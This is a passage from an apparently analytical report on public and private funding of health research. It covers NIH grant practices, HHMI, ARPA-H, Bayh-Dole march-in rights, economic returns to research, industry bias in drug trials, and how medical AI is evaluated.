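This and Azoulay and Greenblatt's finding that panels reward novelty can both be true, because Azoulay and Greenblatt compare NIH grant holders with one another, while Packalen and Bhattacharya compare NIH-backed papers with everyone else's. The NIH could renew the more novel of its own grants and still be slow to fund the newest ideas. Some delay is unavoidable, because a scientist needs months to write a proposal and the agency needs months to judge it. But that was also true in the 1990s, so it cannot explain the change.

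Before Bhattacharya became NIH director in 2025, he and Packalen wrote *Encouraging Edge Science through NIH Funding Practices*, a policy brief for the Stanford research institute SIEPR. They linked the agency's caution partly to the age of its grant holders. The median grant holder was in their thirties in the 1980s and is now in their mid-forties, and younger scientists are more likely to try new ideas.

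### The Howard Hughes comparison

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds scientists on terms close to Manso's contract. It is a charity, so it does not fit neatly into a division between public and private funders. It urges the scientists it appoints to take risks and supports them for five years at a time, often with renewal. Scientists whose appointments end get two more years of funding to adjust. An R01 grant lasts three to five years, commits the scientist to specific aims, and ends immediately if the NIH does not renew it.

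Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, following both groups until 2006. To make the groups comparable, the study estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from their earlier record and gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the appointees. It then measured how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, so that fixed differences in talent would cancel out.

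HHMI appointment raised the number of papers scientists published by 39 percent and the number among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. Appointees also produced 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less often than the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment. They used a wider range of new keywords, which suggests they moved into new subjects.

The economists read the extra flops as evidence that HHMI scientists took bigger risks. But these scientists published 39 percent more papers overall and 35 percent more flops, so about the same share of their papers flopped. The share that became top papers rose by roughly 40 percent. This looks like better science at the same failure rate, which is weaker evidence of risk-taking than a rise in the shares of both flops and top papers would have been.

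The success of HHMI scientists may also partly reflect how they were selected. HHMI chooses them carefully, and its judges may recognise people who are about to have an exceptional decade. Matching on past papers and prizes cannot rule that out. Appointees also get money and prestige, either of which might help them even under strict rules.

An early version of the study, which MIT News reported in 2009, also compared HHMI scientists with 92 holders of MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to highly promising projects and can extend to about ten years. HHMI scientists had produced twice as many papers in the top 5 percent as the prize winners with ordinary NIH grants, but only about as many as the MERIT holders. In the top 1 percent, they were still 50 percent ahead of the MERIT group. Scientists with longer-term public money thus came closer to HHMI's results, although the NIH had also picked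 them for their promise.

Azoulay told MIT News that the paper does not conclude that the NIH should become a version of HHMI. Society also benefits from the incremental work that follows a discovery, which shorter, narrower projects can do. HHMI has patient rules partly because it has an endowment, so the source of the money still matters. A public agency that wants to copy those rules needs political protection.

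### Public programmes that aim for risk

The NIH has tried to make room for bolder work inside its existing system. It created the Pioneer Award in 2004, and later the New Innovator and Transformative Research awards, all lasting five years. In 2021 it made 106 such awards, worth $329 million over their lifetimes. That was equivalent to 1.4 percent of that year's R01-type awards by number and 1.8 percent by money. If ordinary review panels do penalise risk, these awards are far too few to make up for it.

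Governments have also set up separate agencies on the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency that paid for much early work on AI. ARPA-H, an American health research agency founded in 2022, gives most decisions to programme managers, specialists who serve for a few years. A manager chooses a medical problem, picks teams from universities and companies, sets measurable milestones, and decides at each one whether to continue. Before starting, the manager must answer questions that George Heilmeier, a DARPA director, drew up in the 1970s, such as what the project would change if it worked and how to tell whether it had. By April 2026 the agency had put more than $3 billion into research through over two dozen programmes, according to ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026).

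A single manager who believes in an idea can fund it without winning over a panel, so the averaging problem largely disappears. But the agency's director writes that when projects miss milestones, "we end them quickly", which looks like the opposite of Manso's advice. The agency tolerates failure across its portfolio but not for long in any one project. That works when early results are a good guide to later ones, as when engineers build a device in stages, but it suits obscure biological questions badly because years may pass before anyone knows whether the idea was wrong.

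One current programme shows how public and company risk can overlap. In September 2026 ARPA-H committed $62 million to building an AI agent for heart care (Hughes, 2026, *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*). AI companies have far more money and could build such an agent themselves. But the programme could also establish how regulators approve this type of software, and if one company paid for that work, its rivals would benefit too. Nelson and Arrow's case for public funding fits that part of the work better than the agency's talk of daring does.

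Britain's version is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began work in 2023 with £800 million. Its programme directors have similar freedom. The 2022 law that created ARIA explicitly lets it favour research with a high risk of failure, and prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. The ten-year protection gives the agency itself a form of the long-term commitment in Manso's contract. ARPA-H has no such protection. The president's budget request for 2027 would cut it from $1.5 billion to $945 million. Congress refused the same cut when he asked for it in 2026.

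Some funders now award grants by lottery. Reviewers first remove unsound proposals, and the funder then draws winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used this method for some grants since 2013, and the British Academy has used it for small research grants since 2022. A lottery saves reviewers from ranking nearly equal proposals, which they do with mixed success, and it stops one hostile reviewer from deciding the result. But if the first screening is strict about feasibility, bold proposals never reach the draw. A lottery also doesn't make renewal more certain, so a scientist who wins a four-year grant still has to worry about the next one.

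### How little anyone has tested

Few evaluations of these programmes measure their effect on science. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed ARPA-H's hiring. It found that 66 of the 118 staff were scientific personnel and recommended better workforce planning. In an earlier review, described in Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H behind on efforts to prevent duplicative research, GAO says*, GAO found that ARPA-H had no plan for avoiding research that others already funded. Both reviews concern how ARPA-H is run. ARPA-H's own 2026 account of its performance relies on internal targets and indicators.

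An impact evaluation compares a programme's results with what would have happened without it. Such evaluations are rare across the government. In a 2020 GAO survey, only about a third of federal managers said they had access to rigorous evaluations of any kind.

ARPA-H would be hard to evaluate today, even carefully. The agency is four years old, and medical research often takes much longer to reach patients. It also has too few programmes for a simple count of successes to be a reliable measure of its performance. Suppose one in ten of its programmes will eventually produce a major advance, compared with one in twenty at a worse agency. If each ran 25 programmes, luck could easily make the worse agency look better. The better agency would have at most one success about 27 percent of the time, and the worse one would have at least two about 36 percent of the time.

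Random assignment could answer some of these questions sooner, and grant lotteries already provide it. The winners and losers passed the same screening and were separated by chance, so a funder can compare their later work without worrying that its judges picked better scientists. Funders could test the terms of a grant the same way. An agency could choose its winners as usual, randomly give half of them five years of support and the other half ten, and see which group tries riskier projects and what comes of them. That would separate the effect of more patient terms from the effect of choosing exceptional people, which the Howard Hughes study could not fully do.

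## Who gains from publicly and privately funded health research

The terms of a grant also settle who owns what the scientist invents. Until 1980 the US government generally kept the patents on inventions it had paid for. The Bayh-Dole Act of that year let universities, businesses and nonprofit organisations keep them, in the hope that owners who stood to profit would turn more inventions into products. Universities and companies clearly gained from the change, but people still disagree about whether patients and taxpayers got a fair share.

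### Who owns an invention made with public money

Under the procedure described in GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026), a scientist who invents something with federal money tells their employer, which has two months to inform the funding agency. The employer then has up to two years to decide whether to keep ownership, and usually another year to apply for a patent. An employer that keeps ownership must try to bring the invention to market. The government gets a free licence to use the invention for its own purposes, and can take ownership if the employer misses a deadline.

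Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, funding recipients kept 56 percent of the inventions they reported, gave up 21 percent, and were still deciding about most of the rest. Low commercial potential was the reason in 72 percent of the cases where they gave up an invention. Small companies gave up 8 percent of their inventions, compared with 28 percent for large companies.

Universities rarely make products, so they license their patents to companies in exchange for royalties. The law requires a university to share that income with the inventor and spend the rest on research or education. Taxpayers receive none of it directly. Most patents earn little, and a 2013 Brookings study estimated that 87 percent of university licensing offices did not cover their costs in 2012. A few patents earn a great deal. Scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles invented the prostate cancer drug Xtandi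 with the help of federal grants, and in 2016 the university and its partners sold their rights to future royalties for $1.14 billion.

Supporters of the Bayh-Dole Act often point out that before 1980 the government had licensed fewer than 5 percent of its roughly 28,000 patents. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg replied that many of these patents came from defence contractors that could have kept ownership but chose not to. The low rate may therefore be due more to the inventions' limited commercial value than to how the government managed them.

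Patents are a small part of what companies get from public science. Universities and hospitals hold most patents that come directly from NIH grants, according to SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, while companies mostly learn from published papers. The Bayh-Dole Act gives the government no rights over a drug if its makers only drew on published papers.

### The march-in right

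The act lets a federal agency "march in" and order the owner of an invention to license it to someone else, or grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) lists four grounds for doing this: the owner is not putting the invention to practical use, a health or safety need remains unmet, the owner is not meeting federal requirements for public use, or a licensee has broken an agreement to manufacture in the United States.

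Agencies have received about a dozen petitions to march in under the Bayh-Dole Act, most of them about the prices of drugs and other medical products, and have rejected them all. Several concerned Xtandi, which could cost $178,000 a year without insurance. The petitioners argued that this price violated the act's requirement to make inventions available on "reasonable terms". In 2023 the health department replied that the drug was widely available and that the procedure would take too long to lower the price before the patents expired.

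Later that year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the rules for the act, published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price. About 91 percent of the 51,762 public comments supported it, and all 52 comments from universities opposed it. As of December 2025, NIST had no date for finishing the guidance because the agencies could not agree.

In August 2025 the government threatened to use the power for a different purpose. The Commerce Department wrote to Harvard, alleging that the university had reported inventions late, ignored the preference for American manufacturing and failed to develop some of its patents. The letter opened the march-in process but did not order Harvard to license anything, and in February 2026 GAO still counted no case in which an agency had exercised the right. Granted AI (2026), a vendor that writes about grants, nonetheless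 called the letter the first use of march-in authority.

### Does the public pay twice?

Critics of drug prices say Americans pay for the research through their taxes and then again at the pharmacy. A study for the health department, which GAO cites, found that brand-name drugs cost at least 3.22 times as much in the United States as in comparable countries in 2022. One person GAO interviewed said Xtandi cost some American patients about $190,000 that year, but $30,000 to $57,000 in other rich countries, whose taxpayers had not funded the UCLA work.

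Universities and companies argue that a grant pays for the discovery of a drug, but somebody else has to pay for the trials. They say no company will pay for them if its rivals can sell the same drug as soon as the trials show it works.

Both arguments can be right, depending on the drug. Suppose a final trial costs $300 million and has a 60 percent chance of success. The company needs to earn more than $500 million from a successful drug to make the trial worthwhile.

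| Earnings if the drug succeeds (million dollars) | With exclusive rights | If march-in halves them | Does the company still run the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-selling drug | 2,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Modest drug | 600 | 300 | No |

March-in would do the least harm to the best-selling drugs that attract the complaints. But investors cannot tell in advance which drugs will sell best, and they count on the best-sellers to pay for the failures. The $500 million figure also leaves out the cost of earlier failures and years of waiting.

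The closest thing to a test of whether price rules deter companies came in 1989, when the NIH began requiring companies that signed research agreements with its own laboratories to charge reasonable prices. Companies objected, and the agency dropped the rule in 1995. The number of agreements then rose, but partly because the NIH started counting simple exchanges of research materials, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

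March-in could lower few drug prices. An academic study that GAO describes counted 883 new drugs approved from 1985 to 2022, of which only 68 had any patent that disclosed federal funding. For 18 of those, every patent disclosed it. For the other 50, a rival would also need permission to use the company's own patents. The small number weakens both the hope that march-in would make medicines affordable and the warning that it would ruin drug development. Universities respond that march-in based on price would reach beyond medicine and could frighten investors away from start-ups in every field.

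Governments can also negotiate lower drug prices. Under a 2022 law, Medicare negotiated a lower price for Xtandi that takes effect in 2027. The law applies no matter who paid for the research.

### Company patents from NIH grants

Companies gain from published public research whether or not they license anything. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) also tried to measure how much they gain in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, the windfall study that supported the link between grants and company patents.

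The economists divided NIH funding by disease, scientific field and year into 14,085 areas. In each, they examined applications ranked within 25 places of the cutoff where an institute's money ran out. By chance alone, about half of an area's borderline applications should win. An area where more than half won had received a windfall, and the economists compared its later patents with those of less lucky areas. Windfalls did not predict an area's funding in the years before or after, as expected if they were due to luck.

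| Extra company patents per $10 million | Patents that cite NIH-funded papers | All patents in related areas |
|---|---|---|
| Using all changes in funding | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Using windfalls only | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The right-hand column matters more for judging the public's contribution, because the total number of patents would not rise if NIH grants merely replaced research that companies would have done anyway. The total did rise, so Azoulay and colleagues prefer the figure of 2.7. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 5.4. The estimates that use all changes in funding are more precise, but they do less to rule out the possibility that promising science attracted both funding and patents.

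*The Economic Impact of Lowering NIH's Budget and Indirect Cost Rate* (Guo, Seshadri and Taber, 2025) cites an estimate from the same study that those patents are worth $20 million to $30 million to the companies that own them. On that basis, shareholders gain two to three dollars for every dollar of NIH money, not counting any benefits to patients.

Patients' gains are probably larger and much harder to attribute to research. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that longer lives were worth $2.6 trillion a year to Americans between 1970 and 1998, while the country spent about $36 billion on medical research in 1995. Less smoking and safer roads account for some of those extra years, but if research produced even a tenth of the gain, it returned about seven times its cost.

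A cut to the NIH would take a long time to affect patients. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the budget for Congress, expects a 10 percent cut to reduce the number of new drugs by 4.5 percent, but only in the third decade. That would mean about 30 fewer drugs over 30 years, according to Roll Call's *CBO finds health agency cuts would result in fewer new drugs* (2025).

### The return to the whole economy

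Some economists study how public research affects national productivity rather than patents. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five agencies, including the NIH. They looked for changes that had little to do with the state of the economy and tracked productivity for up to 15 years afterward. Civilian research raised productivity, with the clearest gains after eight years or more. They found no clear effect from defence research.

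Their estimate of the return depends on two quantities. The first is how much business output rises when the stock of civilian public research grows by 1 percent, which they put at about 0.06 percent. The second is the size of that stock, which has averaged 3.9 percent of national output:

return = 0.06 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 1.5

An extra dollar of public research capital adds about $1.50 to output each year. The full estimates behind this figure run from 140 to 210 percent. Other economists have usually found lower returns. ITIF's *How Reducing Federal R&D Reduces GDP Growth* (2025) gives a range of 30 to 100 percent for the academic literature.

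*Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, a CBO working paper by Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026), modelled an extra $30 billion a year for civilian research over ten years, funded by borrowing. One method, based largely on Fieldhouse and Mertens's results, gave $5.15 of extra output per federal dollar over 30 years. The other, based on the number of researchers the money would employ and train, gave $1.98. CBO weights the two equally, for an average of $3.57. It discounts future gains at 7 percent a year, so this total is not comparable with an annual rate of return.

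Taxpayers gain from the research as workers and consumers, even though the Treasury does not get its money back. Faster growth recovers about 35 cents of each dollar, mainly through taxes, but faster growth and more borrowing also raise interest rates on the whole federal debt. Counting interest, the deficit rises by $2.32 per dollar of research. If Congress cut other spending to pay for the research, the cost would be only 11 cents.

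These figures cover all civilian research, about half of which the NIH funds. Most of the evidence in Fieldhouse and Mertens's study comes from changes in NASA's budget, and the returns to health research may differ. Their results were similar but less precise when they excluded NASA.

Other countries share the benefits too. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, tracked productivity in 69 foreign economies and estimated that the United States captures only about half the gains from its public civilian research. Poorer countries benefited most. Nelson and Arrow's argument about companies also applies to nations, since a government that counts only domestic gains will spend less on research than would be best for the world.

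### What the $2.57 figure measures

Campaigners for the NIH often say that every dollar it spends returns $2.57. The figure comes from *NIH's Role in Sustaining the U.S. Economy* (2026), a report by United for Medical Research, whose members include universities, patient organisations and Thermo Fisher, which sells laboratory equipment. The report divides $94.15 billion of "economic activity" by the $36.58 billion in grants that the NIH awarded in fiscal 2025.

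The economic activity counted here is the spending that follows from research funding. A university pays a technician, who pays rent, and the laboratory buys a centrifuge from a manufacturer, which pays its own staff. A government model of links between industries adds up these rounds of spending. The total would be the same if every experiment failed, and building a road or a prison would also produce a large figure. The calculation leaves out new medicines and what the same money would have done elsewhere.

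The group also calls $2.57 a 250 percent return on investment, but even if the $2.57 figure is right, the gain on each dollar is 157 percent. CBO's estimate of this kind of spending effect is far smaller, at $1.15 of extra output per dollar over the first year, falling to 50 cents over two years as the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response.

### Federal and company money in university laboratories

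When federal money runs short, companies may pay for university research instead, and the results then go to different people. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues linked payroll records for research grants at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017 with tax, patent and publication records. Their main sample contains about 18,000 people. They compared researchers in narrow fields where federal funding suddenly and temporarily fell by at least 40 percent with researchers in fields that had no such drop.

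| Outcome for researchers whose field was cut | Change |
|---|---|
| Total research funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | +29% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | −80% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | about +100% |
| Papers published | −15% |

Founding a company is rare, so the 80 percent fall amounts to a small number of start-ups. The lost papers tended to be more basic and more influential, while the extra patents drew fewer citations. Companies also owned more of the patents. When a private company owned a university researcher's patent, that company had funded the research more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent if ownership were random.

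Babina and colleagues think differences in contracts explain why there were fewer papers but twice as many inventors. A loss of money alone could explain the drop in papers, but it probably wouldn't explain the rise in inventors. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or start a company, while corporate sponsors write agreements that give themselves broad rights to the results.

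NBER's *Are Federal and Private Research Funding Substitutes?* summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 235,000 people from 2001 to 2016. The federal government supplied 82 percent of their funding and companies 11 percent. A 10 percent rise in the federal share lowered a researcher's chance of getting a patent by 0.4 percentage points, about half the average chance, but did not reduce the number of highly cited patents. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with more federal money were more likely to stay in academia or join a start-up. Those with more private money were more likely to join established companies, so companies that sponsor research may also be paying for a chance to recruit.

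An earlier episode had a similar result. When the US military cut its funding of university research by nearly two-thirds in the early 1970s, many young scientists moved to industry. Gross found in *Retreating from Science* that some of them patented more, but that science-based innovation appears to have declined overall.

A rise in patents can therefore mean different things, depending on who is patenting and how funding changed. When drug companies patent more after an NIH windfall, it suggests that they are building on open science, while a rise in patents by university scientists after a federal cut suggests that less of the science is open.

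### Who wins the grants

Grants pay salaries and build careers long before any drug exists, and the money is concentrated in a few states and universities. By United for Medical Research's figures, California, New York, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Maryland received 45 percent of NIH grant money in fiscal 2025. NIH grants that year came to about $480 per resident in Massachusetts and $60 in Texas. In the 1990s, according to Campbell and colleagues, the top 100 universities received more than 80 percent of all federal research money that went to higher education. The NIH programme for states that have received little funding receives only about 1 percent of the agency's budget.

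Concentrating funding in a few universities may be efficient if the best scientists work there. It also reinforces itself, because a university with many grants can afford the equipment and staff that help it win more.

In 1983, 18 percent of the scientists leading projects funded by the NIH's R01 grants were 36 or younger, and by 2010 the share was 3 percent, according to a 2015 article by Ronald Daniels, the president of Johns Hopkins University. Longer training accounts for part of the decline. The NIH now gives early-career applicants some preference.

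In 2011 the economist Donna Ginther and colleagues reported that Black scientists who applied for NIH R01 grants between 2000 and 2006 were 10 percentage points less likely to win than white scientists with similar training, publications, previous awards and employers. An NIH team later studied applications from 2011 to 2015 and found success rates of 10.7 percent for Black applicants and 17.7 percent for white applicants. Choice of topic explained about a fifth of the gap. Black applicants more often proposed studies of communities and populations, which won less often than laboratory work on molecules and cells. A further NIH analysis found that much of this disadvantage arose because the institutes handling those topics funded a smaller share of all their applications. These studies can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from reviewer bias and how much from unrecorded differences,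 such as mentoring.

NIH spending on a disease only loosely matches the harm the disease does. Researchers compared the agency's 2006 spending on 29 conditions with the years of healthy life that Americans lost to each. The losses explained 33 percent of the variation in spending, slightly less than in a similar study ten years before. Based on those losses, AIDS received about $2.5 billion more than expected, and depression received $719 million less. Some mismatch is reasonable, because some diseases offer more promising science than others. Classifying spending by disease can also be misleading, since research on one disease often leads to patents for another.

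### The mRNA vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines made by Moderna and by Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech benefited all these groups. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, to teach the immune system to recognise the virus. The biochemist Katalin Karikó spent the 1990s at the University of Pennsylvania trying to use mRNA as a medicine. Reviewers repeatedly rejected her grant applications, and the university demoted her in 1995.

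In 2005 Katalin Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed that a small chemical change stopped mRNA from provoking a harmful immune reaction. NIH grants to Weissman helped pay for the work, although the same public system had also refused to fund the idea. The Bayh-Dole Act let their university own the patents. The university licensed them to a company that sublicensed them to Moderna and BioNTech for about $75 million each. Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

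The government owned a second key invention outright. Scientists at the NIH, Dartmouth College and the Scripps Research Institute had found a way to hold a coronavirus protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and both vaccines use this method. Bayh-Dole does not cover inventions by federal employees, so the NIH could license this one and collect royalties itself.

A 2023 study in the *BMJ* found that the US government spent $31.9 billion on mRNA covid-19 vaccines, only $337 million of it before the pandemic. The government spent $29.2 billion on buying doses and $2.2 billion on clinical trials.

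Moderna and Pfizer made different deals with the US government. The government promised Moderna up to $955 million for development, including its large final trial, and then ordered 100 million doses for $1.5 billion, so taxpayers took on much of Moderna's scientific risk as well as its commercial risk. Pfizer turned down American research money and accepted a $1.95 billion order, which the government would pay for only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. This gave Pfizer and BioNTech a guaranteed customer if they succeeded, but they kept the scientific risk, although the German government gave BioNTech up to €375 million.

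Pfizer and Moderna sold more than $110 billion worth of Covid-19 vaccines in 2021 and 2022, and Pfizer split its profits with BioNTech. Moderna paid the NIH $400 million under a licence agreed in late 2022. In 2024, BioNTech agreed to pay the NIH $791.5 million and the University of Pennsylvania $467 million to settle royalty disputes. The two payments to the NIH, which shares some of the money with Dartmouth and Scripps, total about 1 percent of the 2021 and 2022 sales.

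Estimates of the lives saved by Covid-19 vaccines vary widely. Researchers at Imperial College London calculated that vaccines of all kinds prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease worldwide in their first year. A 2025 study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University put the worldwide total at 2.5 million through 2024. A Commonwealth Fund analysis had estimated 3.2 million by late 2022 for the United States alone, where most doses were mRNA vaccines.

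Even if the American estimate is ten times too high, the $31.9 billion would have saved 320,000 lives at about $100,000 each. US agencies routinely value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so on those numbers the public got excellent value. A smaller payment to the companies would have been better still, provided they had moved just as fast.

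## Whether the sponsor changes what medical research and medical AI find

Companies pay for most late-stage trials of the medicines they hope to sell. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of studies on whether company funding affects the results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. They typically collect trials of one kind of drug or device, sort them by funder, and count how often the results in each group favour the product.

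### What company trials report

The best-known summary of this work is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies that together covered more than 8,000 trials.

It reports its findings as risk ratios, each of which is the share of company-funded trials with some feature divided by the share of other trials with that feature. If 50 of 100 independently funded trials favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 company-funded trials did.

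| Feature of the trial | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| The results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| The blinding is adequate | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| The conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

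The estimate for harms is too imprecise to be very informative. The other rows show that company trials reported more favorable findings about the product and their conclusions matched their results less often.

Company trials did as well as others on reviewers' standard checks for bias, so poor technique does not explain the gap. The checks cover whether chance alone decided who got which treatment, whether staff could predict the next assignment, whether too many patients dropped out and whether the researchers left out results they had planned to report. Company trials did better on blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment.

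The checklist covers how researchers run a trial, but a sponsor can also influence the result by choosing what to test. For example, a company could compare its new painkiller with half the usual dose of an old one. The trial could pass every check, and the new drug would probably still do better. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, says sponsors can also shape a study through the framing of the question, the analysis of the data and "spin" in the write-up.

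In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Bero called the evidence of bias "definitive", but the review itself rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 company-sponsored trials, of which 364 (89 percent) favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 92 percent when companies paid for everything and 80 percent when others shared the cost. Doctors mostly cite trials of treatments that work, so a list of the most cited trials will contain many successes. This selection effect cannot easily explain the 12-point difference between the two groups, although companies may be more willing to share the cost of a less promising product.

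### Vioxx

US regulators approved Vioxx, Merck's arthritis drug, in 1999. Merck hoped it would be easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and paid for a trial that compared it with one of them, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. The results appeared in 2000. Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems, but 17 of them had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or Vioxx had caused them. The paper left out three heart attacks among the Vioxx patients, because Merck had stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. Including those three, there were 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and 4 among those taking naproxen.

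Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another of its own trials found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. A scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Khan and colleagues cite Vioxx as an example of misleading research that kept a drug's harms from patients. The checklist can miss such problems because the first trial was randomised and blinded, and its flaws were in the choice of comparison drug, the cut-off date and the interpretation. Merck also paid for the trial that settled the question of harm.

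### The companies' replies

Companies can say that their trials succeed more often because they choose better products to test. They drop most weak drugs after Phase II, so the rest should do well. Suppose companies test products with a 60 percent chance of success and universities test products with a 47 percent chance. Even without bias, the risk ratio would be about 1.28, almost exactly what the Cochrane review found.

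This is a serious objection, and the review cannot rule it out as an explanation for the trials' results. The objection doesn't explain why the conclusions of company trials match their results less often, because a better drug should improve both. That finding comes from only six studies, however, and its confidence interval nearly reaches 1.

Companies also work under closer supervision than most academic researchers. Before a drug goes on sale, the FDA's statisticians usually reanalyse the patient data, and the company has to name its main outcome in advance. But the FDA mainly assesses whether a drug works and is safe enough. A company can often establish that with a placebo trial, which doesn't show whether the drug is better than the one doctors already prescribe.

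Companies have also been better than universities at publishing results. In 2018 Ben Goldacre and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* on trials in the European Union's register that were due to have posted results. Companies had posted them for 68 percent of their trials, and universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors for 11 percent. Doctors cannot learn from unreported trials, so on this point the public sector did far more damage to the evidence. Companies are less open with the underlying data. Among the 409 highly cited trials, the full protocol was available for 359, but only five simply made their data available.

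The direction of the bias may also depend on what the company stands to lose. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of whether statins protect the arteries. Studies without company funding found larger benefits than company-funded ones. A company that relies on an inflated animal result may waste a fortune on human trials, so it has good reason to want accurate results at that stage. Even so, 18 of 19 company-funded studies drew conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others.

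### Accuracy and patient benefit in medical AI

Khan and colleagues, whose own funding is largely public, worry that medical AI will repeat the history of medicines. They describe a patient/industry trade-off, in which the products that bring a company the quickest profit are not always the ones that help patients most. Companies can avoid this trade-off with some products, such as software that schedules doctors' shifts, and a company that earns doctors' trust may sell more in the long run. But Khan and colleagues think pressure for quick returns leads developers to settle for evidence that is easy to collect.

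The easiest evidence to produce is an accuracy score. A developer runs the model on stored records with known answers and counts how often it is right. Two common versions are sensitivity, the share of sick people a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Once the records are in order, calculating these takes very little time.

A patient-important outcome is something patients would notice and care about, such as survival, a stroke, loss of sight or the ability to do everyday tasks. Measuring one usually takes a randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to care with or without the AI, then follow both groups for months or years.

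Medical researchers were taking shortcuts long before AI. Khan and colleagues cite a 2008 study that found only 18 percent of registered diabetes trials used a patient-important outcome as their main measure. Many trials instead use a surrogate, a measurement such as blood sugar that researchers expect to change with patients' health.

A model can become more accurate without helping anyone. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms, and 100 of them have breast cancer. In 70 of them, the cancer grows slowly, and treatment would work just as well if doctors found it at the next screening. In the other 30, it grows quickly, and treatment works only if doctors find it now.

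| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing cancers found (of 70) | 50 | 62 |
| Fast-growing cancers found (of 30) | 15 | 15 |
| Sensitivity | 65% | 77% |
| Women whom early detection saves | 15 | 15 |

The new model is clearly more accurate, but it saves no more lives. Twelve extra women get treatment two years earlier than they need it.

Transpara is a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions on the same stored images. The newer version was better at flagging cancers that screening had already found, giving its top score to 93.5 percent of them, up from 87.1 percent. It was no better at flagging interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. It gave its top score to 44.5 percent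 of those, compared with 45.0 percent for the old version.

Scores on stored data may not carry over to a working clinic either. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54 percent of cancers, compared with 44 percent for the first radiologist who read each image, but had slightly lower specificity. When the researchers then ran it on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect their care, the images differed enough from the stored ones that they had to reset the threshold at which it flagged possible cancer.

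It is harder to show that company money is the cause, because university researchers also publish accuracy scores from stored data. Trials are slow and expensive for them too. Khan and colleagues do not compare company-funded AI studies with publicly funded ones, and their warning that an algorithm could steer doctors towards unnecessary tests or costly drugs is hypothetical. No equivalent of the Cochrane review exists for medical AI.

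### A public trial and a company benchmark

Two of this year's most prominent studies of medical AI had different kinds of funder. In January, *The Lancet* published the final results of a Swedish mammography trial (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In October, *Science* published Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO.

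| | Swedish trial | Microsoft study |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres, Swedish government | Microsoft |
| Product's maker | ScreenPoint Medical | Microsoft |
| Subjects | 105,915 women at routine screening | 304 published cases and a set of emergency admissions, all simulated |
| Comparison | Two radiologists without AI | General physicians |
| Main measure | Interval cancers | Correct diagnoses |

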